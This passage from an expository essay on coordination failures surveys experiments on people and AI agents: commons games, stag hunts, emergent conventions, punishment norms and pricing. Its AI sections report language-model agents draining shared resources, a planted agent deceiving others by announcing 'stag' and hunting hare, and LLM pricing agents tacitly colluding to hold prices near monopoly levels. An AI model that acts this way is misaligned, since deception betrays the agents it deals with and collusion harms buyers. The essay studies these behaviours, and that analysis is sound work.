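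The average race was worth only about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest amount a price can move. But Aquilina and colleagues found that, across the whole market, races act like a tax of 0.5 basis points on trading, or $50 on every $1 million. Traders who post offers expect to lose some of them to faster firms, and they recover the loss by giving everyone slightly worse prices. A market design without races would cut the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17 per cent. For share trading worldwide, the estimated total is about $5 billion a year.

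That last figure extrapolates from one exchange over about two months. It also measures how much money firms compete for, not how much they waste competing. If firms spend nearly all of it on cables, aerials and engineers, the waste is close to $5 billion. If the leading six keep much of it as profit, a large part is a transfer from other investors. Abolishing the races would then raise total welfare but hurt the current winners, so the equilibrium would be poor but not Pareto-inferior.

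### The social media trap

People can also use a product mainly because being without it is worse when everyone else has it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues (2023) tested this in an experiment with more than 1,000 college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists would normally treat these sums as the value of the apps to their users.

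The researchers then asked the students to value a deactivation that included all participating students at their university. The average user was now willing to pay $28 for this on TikTok and $10 on Instagram. Together, the two TikTok answers imply that other people's use costs a student who is off the app $87 over four weeks. When asked directly, students without a TikTok account said they would pay a similar amount, $67 on average, for the others to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues calculated that 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users would be better off if the app did not exist.

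The experiment attached real payments to the answers, which makes them more credible than answers to an opinion poll. But students may have thought a university-wide deactivation was unlikely, in which case they could bid high to express disapproval with little risk of having to pay. A student who would pay for a month's break might also dislike a permanent ban. By the same calculation, more than a third of TikTok users benefit from the app, so abolishing it would not make everyone better off unless the other users compensated them.

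These sums do not show whether the trap is a prisoner's dilemma. It would be one if the few remaining users had an advantage over the rest, because people who had left would then return. But if TikTok is dull once a student's friends have gone, students who left together would have no reason to return, and their only problem is coordinating the departure.

### Language models with a shared resource

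Researchers can restart a group of AI agents under different rules as often as they like, which a university cannot do with its students. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five copies of the same language model fish a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches in private, learned what the others had taken, and talked. The remaining fish then doubled, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons remained, they did not recover. Starting from a full lake, each agent could take 10 tons every month, or 120 tons over a year, while emptying the lake in the first month gave each agent only 20 tons. Two other scenarios, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, used the same mathematics.

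Every model played each scenario five times. Of the 13 models in the main comparison, eight never kept the resource alive for the full 12 months, and some destroyed it in the first month every time. The best, GPT-4o, succeeded in 8 of its 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4-turbo with 6. In a further test, four GPT-4o agents shared the resource for three months before a selfish newcomer joined them. These groups succeeded in 33 per cent of runs, compared with 53 per cent in the main experiment.

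Those models are now long out of date, but the experiment's findings about the causes of failure are still useful. Many of the models did not understand the problem. When asked to choose a catch with no group involved, they picked a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. The better a model was at calculating the sustainable catch, the longer its groups lasted. Among the more successful models, agents overused the resource by 22 per cent more when they could not communicate.

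Groups also survived about four months longer on average when one extra sentence told each agent that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues took the idea from moral philosophy, where people test an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. But the stated amount was the sustainable limit, so the agents no longer had to calculate it themselves. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the moral question and how much from the number.

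*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and did not let them talk. Four copies of a model each managed a household that produced electricity by day and needed it at night. After using its own surplus, each household was still 2.75 kilowatt-hours short every night, or 11 for the group, and could draw on a shared reserve that refilled fastest when half full. The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted. They warned that heavy use would reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone, but did not ask the agents to protect it.

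The team ran GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 ten times each in six conditions, for a total of 180 runs of 24 rounds each. When the reserve could replace at least 11 kilowatt-hours a day, all three models kept it at or very near a healthy level. When it could replace at most 9.17, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs at the normal, low setting for reasoning effort. Most of the harm fell on the agents themselves, who had to buy expensive grid electricity, more than 90 per cent of it in the second half of the runs. Closing the gap of 1.83 kilowatt-hours would have required each agent to switch off less than half a kilowatt-hour a night, out of the 3 that its household could do without.

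Selfishness alone does not explain this result, because purely self-interested agents can preserve the reserve if they care enough about their own future supply. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four such agents would do so if each round counted for 95 per cent as much as the one before, so that a shortage 14 rounds away mattered about half as much as one now. At 90 per cent, where a shortage only 7 rounds away counts for about half, the agents would drain the reserve roughly as badly as the language models did.

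The models therefore behaved as if they were impatient, but poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills could have produced the same behaviour. The calculation is also approximate, because it considers only agents that follow a fixed rule and assumes that the game never ends, whereas the real runs stopped without warning after 24 rounds.

### What instructions can do

The energy experiment did not test any remedy, but in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried changing the agents' instructions. Five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power, and each could request between 2 and 8. If requests totalled more than 20, the server multiplied each one by (20/total)². Five requests for 4 units each were met in full, but if every agent asked for 8, each received only 2.

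An agent that wants as much computing power as possible should nevertheless ask for 8, whatever the others request. If the other four ask for 4 each, for example, it gets about 5.6 units by asking for 8, instead of 4. If the others all ask for 8, it gets 2 units by doing the same, but only about 1.2 by asking for 4. The game is a five-player prisoner's dilemma.

One version of the instructions told the agents to put the quality of their own work first and avoiding cuts second. Another reversed the order, and a third gave both goals without ranking them. The researchers ran each version three times, with five rounds per run. The second and third versions led to less waste than the first, but no version ended the overuse. Although the agents received a report on the cuts after every round, some kept their requests high and left it to others to ask for less.

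An agent whose first priority is avoiding cuts has no selfish reason to ask for too much, so the incentives explain only part of the failure. Five agents can divide 20 units in many ways, and the rules did not determine who should take less.

Instructions also failed when a job needed volunteers. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents had five rounds to divide up the three steps of a project. The instructions stated that the project would fail if any step remained unassigned. When two of the steps paid badly for the time they took, the agents left work unclaimed in all three runs. The externality here is a benefit, because the whole group gains when an agent takes a badly paid step, but that agent alone bears the burden.

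The same team's experiment on priority in a queue is harder to classify. Agents A, B and C shared a single processor, which each needed for a six-hour stage and later a four-hour one. Only the first 20 hours were cheap, and no agent could afford to finish after that. An agent that had just completed a stage could move one of the others to the front of the queue. In four of six trials A moved C ahead of B, and it never used the option to help B. When the option was free, A and C tended to use all the cheap hours and finish their jobs, leaving B unable to finish. A fee of $80 per use made this outcome less common.

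Huang and colleagues count the alliance as a failure, and B does suffer from it. But if the agents had kept to the original order, their first stages would have used 18 of the 20 cheap hours, and nobody could have paid for a second stage. With the alliance, they completed two jobs instead of none. That may be unfair to B, but returning to the original order would make A and C worse off.

### Whether more capable models do better

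In the 2024 lake experiment, the most capable models did best. Every member of the group gets six times as much from restraint as from immediate collapse, so an agent that can work this out has a selfish reason to look for an agreement.

The newer evidence is mixed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the energy experiment at the highest level of scarcity with more reasoning effort. For Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, the reserve's average shortfall below its healthy level dropped from 46 to 10 per cent, but GPT-5.4-mini and Grok-4.3 did not improve. The team also cites earlier experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and others in which capable models failed to work together even though doing so would not have disadvantaged them. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are small, cheap models, so their results are weak evidence of what the strongest models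 would do.

The answer probably depends on the game. Better reasoning can correct an agent's mistakes about its own interests, which were a large part of the problem at the lake and perhaps in the energy reserve, but it does not help when overuse is the correct selfish choice. The herdsmen in the formula already calculate perfectly, and 99 of them still lose 96 per cent of the pasture's value. On the shared server, a selfish agent that reasons better will discover sooner that it should ask for 8. Researchers could test which problem matters more in practice by putting the strongest current models in both the lake and server games. If the models preserved the lake but still overloaded the server, further gains in intelligence would be unlikely to help, and developers would have to change the agents' goals or the rules of the game.

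## How groups settle on the worse of several equilibria

The shared server has only one equilibrium for selfish agents, and it is poor. A coordination game such as the stag hunt also has a good equilibrium, but groups often settle on a worse one. As with increasing returns, an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it, so each player's choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Game theorists call the problem of explaining which equilibrium a group reaches "equilibrium selection".

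### The pull of the safer choice

Suppose two hunters each earn 4 if both hunt stag, a hunter who hunts stag alone earns 0, and one who hunts hare always earns 3. A hunter who thinks the other will choose stag with probability *p* expects to earn 4*p* from stag, so stag is worth choosing only if *p* is at least 3/4. Both hunting stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the one best for everyone, while both hunting hare is again risk-dominant.

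John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who defined both terms in 1988, compared how much a player loses by being the only one to leave each equilibrium. A hunter loses 1 by leaving joint stag hunting and 3 by leaving joint hare hunting. In a symmetric game with two options, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger loss. Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless thought rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and gave priority to risk dominance.

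Choosing stag becomes riskier as the group grows if everyone must take part for the hunt to succeed. Suppose a successful stag hunt is worth 10 to each hunter, a failed one 0 and a hare 3. Let *p* be the probability that each of the other hunters independently chooses stag. With two hunters, stag is worth choosing if *p* is at least 0.3. With four, all three of the others must choose stag, so *p*³ must be at least 0.3 and *p* at least 0.67. With fifteen, *p* must be at least 0.92.

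### Rare mistakes and the long run

In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, studied players who usually choose the best reply to what others have been doing but occasionally make a mistake. Suppose 100 hunters play the two-player game above with random partners. About 75 hunters must try stag by mistake at the same time for the population to leave all-hare, but about 25 mistakes are enough for it to leave all-stag. As mistakes become rarer, the chance of 75 at once falls much faster than the chance of 25, so the share of time the population spends at all-hare approaches 100 per cent. Economists call a state stochastically stable if the share of time spent in it does not fall to zero as the probability of a mistake does.

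This result concerns the very long run. In a population of 100 where each hunter makes a mistake in 5 per cent of rounds, 25 or more hunters make one in the same round about once in 55 billion rounds. At one round a day, that is once in 150 million years, so a population that starts at all-stag will in practice stay there. In a group of ten with the same error rate, three mistakes in the same round are enough to end all-stag, and that happens about once in 87 rounds. Leaving all-hare takes eight, which happens about once in 600 million rounds.

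Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that the wait can also be short in a large population if people deal only with their neighbours. Suppose the 100 hunters stand in a circle and each meets only the two beside them. A hunter with one neighbour hunting stag and one hunting hare expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare. If two adjacent hunters switch to hare by mistake, each now has a neighbour hunting hare, so both stay with it, and the hunters next to them follow in the next round. This happens about once every five rounds, and hare then takes about 50 rounds to spread round the circle. Stag cannot spread this way, because one stag-hunting neighbour is not enough to make stag worthwhile.

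Which equilibrium a group reaches also depends on how people revise their choices. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo found in 1996 that imitation can favour the better equilibrium. Suppose everyone copies whichever choice earned most in the last round. If two people hunt stag by mistake and happen to meet, they earn 4 each, more than any hare hunter, and the rest copy them.

### Attitudes to risk

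Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, added attitudes to risk to this theory. Their agents value an uncertain payoff *R* not at its average but at

(1/*β*) log E[e^(*βR*)]

where E stands for the average over what the partner might do. A positive *β* gives more weight to lucky outcomes and a negative *β* to unlucky ones, while at zero the formula reduces to the ordinary average. In the hunt that pays 4, 0 and 3, the confidence a hunter needs before choosing stag becomes (e^(3*β*) − 1)/(e^(4*β*) − 1).

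| *β* | Value of an even chance of 4 or nothing | Confidence needed for stag |
|---|---|---|
| **−1** | 0.7 | 97% |
| **−0.5** | 1.1 | 90% |
| **0** | 2.0 | 75% |
| **0.5** | 2.9 | 54% |
| **1** | 3.3 | 36% |

When the required confidence falls below one half, it takes more mistakes to leave all-stag than all-hare, so all-stag becomes the stochastically stable state. The required confidence falls that low only if the agents prefer an even chance of 4 or nothing to a certain 3. Few people like risk that much, and many are averse to it. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) models people using the common estimate that a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. If hunters regard the certain 3 as already theirs, hunting stag means either gaining 1 or losing 3, and that weighting alone raises the required confidence from 75 to about 87 per cent.

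Developers can choose how an AI agent treats risk, which gives them some control over which equilibrium a group of agents reaches. Mohammadi and colleagues proved theorems and ran no experiments, but they cite earlier tests in which risk-seeking learning agents coordinated more often on the higher-payoff equilibrium. However, risk aversion can help when an agent's partners are unfamiliar. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) trained risk-averse agents on standard coordination tasks. With the partners they had trained with, these agents did about as well as agents trained by rival methods, and they were much more reliable with unfamiliar partners. A developer who expects an agent to work with unfamiliar partners may have good reason to make it cautious, even though a whole population of cautious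 agents is more likely to settle on hare.

### When one low effort is enough

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the classic laboratory test with people. Students in groups of 14 to 16 repeatedly chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking. In each round, a student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10.

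Any effort that all the students share is an equilibrium. A student who alone goes one step higher spends 10 cents and gains nothing, while one who goes one step lower saves 10 cents but loses 20. All of them would have liked a shared effort of 7 best. But Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, recounts that the students' first choices varied widely and that within ten rounds 72 per cent of them had dropped to the lowest effort.

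The players understood the game. When the researchers made effort free, 84 per cent immediately chose 7, the highest effort, and 96 per cent did so by the fifth round. When the researchers brought back the cost, 84 per cent were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds, even though the groups had just worked together at full effort.

Under the same payment rule, however, 90 per cent of students who kept the same partner reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Group size is part of the reason. If the others choose either 7 or 1, then 7 is the better choice only when the chance that all of them choose 7 is at least one half. That requires 50 per cent confidence in a single partner, but 95 per cent confidence in each of 14 others. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because pairs whose members changed partners every round showed no clear trend. A student with a fixed partner could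 choose a high effort to encourage that partner to do the same next time.

In a later series by the same researchers, groups of nine earned money according to the group's median effort instead of its lowest, so one cautious student could no longer reduce everyone's earnings. Nearly every group settled within ten rounds on the median of its own first round. This is path dependence, since the same students under the same rules could have ended up at a better equilibrium if their first guesses had been higher.

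These groups reached their equilibria in a few rounds, far too quickly for the theory of rare mistakes to explain. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, fitted a learning model to the data and estimated that the students began very unsure what the others would do and became steadily more certain, until almost no random variation remained and their choices locked in. The early uncertainty pushed large groups towards lower choices, because among 15 people somebody usually guesses low and the rest adjust.

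The lowest-effort game is a hard test because success depends on every member of the group and the players can't talk. Some economists who reviewed the later experiments concluded that coordination failure is the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. People can often talk, or watch one another prepare, before they commit.

### Stag hunts between language models

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had groups of four different language models play the four-player stag hunt that pays 10, 0 and 3. Each game lasted five rounds, and every agent could broadcast one word before each round. Earlier researchers had found that this word raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 per cent. In El Mir and colleagues' baseline, all four agents hunted stag in 77 per cent of rounds.

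The researchers then made one agent in each group always broadcast "stag" and hunt hare. The other agents chose stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round, 43 per cent in the second and 38 per cent in the last. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually gave up on stag for good once they had seen the deception, and models that did this earned 2.42 points a round. Qwen and Llama kept trying, and models that did this earned 0.45. Giving up was the right choice, since no stag hunt could succeed while the deceiver stayed in the group. The result is therefore better evidence of how slowly some models adapt than of groups getting stuck in a poor equilibrium.

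A version without a deceiver is closer to a true coordination failure. The researchers arranged the four agents in a ring, let each see only its two neighbours' messages, and told them about this limit. All four hunted stag together in only 5 per cent of rounds. The average payoff was 2.4, less than the 3 guaranteed for hunting hare. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling the agents, every hunt succeeded.

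El Mir and colleagues suggest that agents who know about the restriction start to worry about the players whose messages they cannot see. That may be true, but the instructions that did not mention the restriction also left out the number of players. Even in groups where every agent saw every message, this change of instructions alone raised success from 70 to 100 per cent. Part of the collapse in the ring may therefore come from the wording of the instructions.

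Cooperation held up better in a less demanding stag hunt, the main setting of *Be Careful Who You Trust*, by Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026). Five copies of one model played, and the hunt succeeded if at least three hunted stag. A successful stag hunter earned 4, an unsuccessful one 0, and a hare hunter 2. For stag to be the better choice, an agent needs only about 39 per cent confidence in each of the others, compared with 67 per cent in El Mir and colleagues' version. The agents chose in turn and could see earlier choices, but the researchers' software secretly reversed some agents' choices, both in the public record and in the hunt itself.

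When one of the five agents' choices was reversed, the group succeeded in 97 per cent of rounds. When four were reversed, it succeeded in 12 per cent, although the agents' original choices would have been enough for success in 78 per cent. Most of the failures therefore came from the reversals themselves, because reversing four of five stag choices leaves only one stag hunter. The agents stayed fairly willing to cooperate, but the games lasted at most four rounds, which gave them little time to lose confidence. Liu and colleagues also had no groups of five without reversals for comparison.

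### Conventions that nobody chose

In many coordination games, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, the equilibria are equally good and the players only need to agree. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used such a game to study how language models form conventions. They repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model at random. In each meeting, both copies picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each copy remembered its last five meetings, and the instructions did not mention a wider population.

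The populations nevertheless agreed on a single letter. With three of the four models, this took about 15 rounds, where a round is as many meetings as there are agents. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when a single agent with no memory showed no preference. With only Q and M available, for example, a Llama 3.1 agent's first choice was M 50.8 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The bias appeared once agents had a history. An agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Since agents nearly always repeat a choice that has just worked, M's lead grew until the group settled on it.

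Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how such biases depend on the number of agents. To simulate very large populations with little compute, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, and drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. Early luck decided the winner in small groups, much as in Arthur's market, but it averaged out in large ones, where the same word won every time. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63 per cent of runs at the smallest size shown and all of them at the largest. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

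A group can reverse its members' individual preference. A single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". Testing agents one at a time would therefore not have predicted the group's choice.

### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may have been reproducing research on coordination games, which is probably in their training data. Barrie and Törnberg described the letter game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and answered that they should repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code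 keeps the last matching word in an agent's inventory, which they say makes agreement trivial.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend that rule as standard in such experiments. When they asked the models whether they were playing one opponent or a whole population, every answer was "one opponent". An agent that believes this and sticks to its first successful letter would make general agreement harder, because different pairs start with different letters. The team had also planted agents that never stopped using a rival letter, and these minorities sometimes got everyone else to switch to it, whereas models that merely followed the textbook advice would have kept the letter most of their partners used. In some Llama 3.1 populations, a settled convention collapsed without any planted agents.

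The reply is convincing about the biases, since no textbook would have taught a model that M beats Q. It is less convincing about agreement itself, because agents that had learned from their training data to repeat successes and switch after failures could reach general agreement without knowing that a population exists. Barrie and Törnberg's test shows whether a model can identify the game when asked, but not whether it uses that knowledge while playing. The dispute matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use language models as stand-ins for people. It matters less for predicting how groups of AI agents will behave, because agents in real use will have been trained on the same texts.

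### How many it takes to change a convention

The critical mass is the share of a population that must switch before the rest follow. Damon Centola and colleagues measured it in people in 2018, using a similar game in which online groups settled on a name and planted participants then insisted on another. They found a threshold of about 25 per cent. Estimates from theoretical models range from 10 to 40 per cent, and those from studies of real social change range from 0.3 to 40 per cent.

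Flint Ashery and colleagues found an even wider range among language models. In one Llama 3 population of 48, a single planted agent, or 2 per cent, was enough to replace the established letter. Llama 2 needed up to 67 per cent. Much of the difference depended on which letter was in place, because a letter that tended to win from a fresh start was also harder to remove.

For most models, the researchers counted a convention as overturned only if the change happened within 30 rounds, and a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates simple agents that copy the majority around them while a few committed ones move about. In many of the settings, the minority always won eventually, and its size mainly affected how long that took. The threshold measured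 over a fixed period therefore depends partly on how long that period is.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the share of planted agents needed to switch a population from one word to another, for many pairs of words and populations of different sizes. In small populations this threshold rose or fell as size increased, but beyond a certain size it stayed constant. The direction of the switch often mattered more than population size. Among DeepSeek agents, 3 per cent could replace one emotion word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. For a different pair, the thresholds were 21 and 29 per cent. In one case the population abandoned a word without any planted agents, and no number of them could bring it back.

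All the agents in each of these populations were copies of one fairly small model, so they shared the same quirks. A mixture of models might behave more like people, whose habits differ.

None of these experiments rewarded one convention more than another, so they do not show how firmly a group would hold on to a worse one. A simple extension could test this by giving agents 1 point for matching on the established word, 2 points for matching on a new word, and nothing for a mismatch. An agent that cares only about its average score should switch once more than a third of its partners use the new word. If populations of language models needed far more than a third, their shared habits would be keeping them on the worse convention, and raising the reward for the better one might not be enough to move them.

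## How repeated play and punishment keep poor outcomes stable

A group may also stick to a worse convention because its members punish anyone who breaks it. This requires repeated play, since a player who will never meet the others again has no reason to fear their retaliation. The threat of retaliation can help a group cooperate, as it might among the fish farmers on Alexander's lake, but it can also keep a group in an outcome that all its members dislike.

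### What patience makes possible

Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects while the other cooperates gets 5. Each plans to cooperate until the other defects, and then to defect forever. A player's discount factor *δ* is the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's, so at *δ* = 0.9 a point next round is worth 0.9 points now.

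Permanent cooperation is worth 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *δ*). Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, so cooperation is at least as good if

3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 1/2. A player who cheats gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round, and at *δ* = 1/2 those later losses are worth exactly 2 points today.

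The threat is weaker if cheating can go unnoticed. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, worked out the threshold when the other player detects cheating only with probability *ρ*. With these payoffs, the threshold is a discount factor of 1/(1 + *ρ*), which is 0.67 if the other player detects cheating half the time and 0.91 if they detect it one time in ten.

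The general result is called the folk theorem, because game theorists knew it for years before anyone published it. If players are patient enough and can see what the others do, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as it gives each player more than the worst the others could force on them. Two players could cooperate in every round, or only in every tenth round for an average payoff of 1.2. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) stress in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theorem describes which outcomes can last but does not predict which one the players will reach.

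### Rules that nobody wants

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day. Everyone must also help kill anyone who breaks a rule, criticises it or fails to enforce it. Every citizen hates the shocks but obeys the rules because they expect everyone else to. The folk theorem allows this, since living with the shocks is still better than the worst the other citizens could inflict.

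Boyd and Richerson (1992) reached a similar conclusion about evolution in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. They studied strategies they called moralistic, in which people cooperate, punish those who do not, and also punish those who fail to punish. If being punished is harmful enough, a population of moralists is stable. Moralists can stabilise any behaviour that would otherwise disadvantage the individual, whether or not it benefits the group.

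Suppose a village of 100 people has a daily ritual that makes each of them lose 1 unit and benefits nobody. If a villager skips it, each of the other 99 gives up 0.01 to make that person lose 0.05. A villager who skips therefore saves 1 but loses 4.95. Refusing to punish saves 0.01, but if the village punishes refusal in the same way, the refuser also loses 4.95. Nobody skips, so the village loses 100 a day to the ritual and nothing to punishment.

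People sometimes punish harmless and even helpful behaviour. In a 2008 study by Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter, participants in 16 groups around the world could contribute to a shared fund and then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Some groups punished generous contributors as much as free riders. In a 2009 experiment by Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy, people who had gone along with a group's wrong ratings of wine then criticised a lone dissenter in public but not in private, so public enforcement is poor evidence that the enforcers support a rule.

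### Who punishes those who do not punish?

Punishing takes effort, and a villager who performs the ritual but never punishes anyone does slightly better than one who does both. If people imitate whoever does best, punishers should disappear, and so should the rule. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that punishing the non-punishers recreates the problem at the next level, since somebody must then punish those who neglect that duty. Alexander's country avoids this in theory because its rule also requires citizens to punish anyone who fails to enforce it, but they would still have to notice who had failed to take part.

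Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) showed in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that punishers' disadvantage shrinks towards zero as offenders become rare. If punishing an offence lowers the punisher's payoff by 1, a punisher falls behind by 10 a month when there are ten offences a month, but by less than 0.1 a month when there is one a year. Henrich and Boyd argue that even a weak tendency to copy the majority can outweigh such a small disadvantage.

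Punishment is also easier to sustain when many people take part. In a later model by Boyd and colleagues, described in Scientific American, people punish only when enough others are ready to join in, and the burden on each punisher falls faster than their number rises. If the burden falls with the square of that number, ten punishers each bear a hundredth of what one would bear alone. Gossip or shunning is enough punishment, as long as it hurts the target.

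Some punishers may even gain more than they lose. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, simulated people who punish only some offences and whose targets contribute more afterwards. Punishment evolved under these conditions because it benefited the punishers. But this explanation works only for useful rules. A villager who shames a neighbour into repairing the irrigation channel gets some of the water, but gains nothing by making the neighbour perform the ritual.

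Harmful rules therefore rest more heavily on conformity and on the fear of being punished for leniency. Both depend on what people expect of one another, so a harmful rule can collapse quickly once enough people stop expecting enforcement, as footbinding did in parts of China. (Machines that enforced a rule regardless of what anyone expected would remove this weakness.)

### Software that keeps prices high

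The threat of retaliation can deter sellers from cutting prices. In tacit collusion, this threat keeps prices above the competitive level without any agreement between sellers. Tacit collusion is the best-measured case of this mechanism among AI agents. It benefits sellers and harms buyers.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published the experiment that started most of this research. Their sellers used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimated long-run profit for each price in each situation. It usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the table after every round. Two such programs, which could not communicate, ended up with most of the extra profit a monopolist would have made. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both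 then returned to the old price over several rounds.

In that market each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) is 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would charge 1.92. With this market's demand formula in the calculation above, two sellers can hold the monopoly price by threatening a permanent return to competition if their discount factor is at least about 0.39. Four sellers need about 0.56, because each has more customers to win by undercutting. The original experiment used 0.95, well above both thresholds, so the folk theorem allows high prices there.

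The Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, which is too slow for most shops. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in the same market with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and could leave notes for themselves, but nobody told them that their competitor was a computer. The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, in 21 runs of 300 rounds each. In one, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and in the other, they mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, and the first produced profits close to a monopolist's. The main results also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

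To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised prices by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, and a sentence about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. A shopkeeper could not have discovered this tendency by asking ChatGPT, which told the researchers it would not help them collude.

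Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* and found a weaker effect. With the first instructions, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was below the competitive price. Garra also tried three remedies. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a seller that set prices at random lowered them further.

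### When the sellers are not alike

In these experiments, competing sellers usually ran copies of one model, which real competitors may not do. Keppo and colleagues tested one difference at a time between agents based on a small DeepSeek model, with ten runs per condition. Two patient agents settled on prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10 per cent when one agent was told to consider only the current round, and to 7 per cent when only one could see its rival's past prices. Pairing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one made almost no difference, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

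These results go in the direction the theory predicts, but the effect is not the predicted size. A seller who cares only about today always gains by undercutting, so the pair with one impatient agent should have reached the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues stopped each run once the prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, so their results cannot show how long the high prices would have lasted.

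They also report that collusion weakens with four sellers and breaks down with five. However, they measure every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Their demand formula implies that the competitive price falls with each added seller, and adjusting the benchmark changes the comparison considerably.

| Patient sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Above the competitive price for that number of sellers |
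|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| **3** | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| **4** | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| **5** | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

On the adjusted measure, four sellers did about as well as two. The five sellers never settled, but buyers still paid well above the competitive price. The figure for five sellers is the average of the lowest price in the last round.

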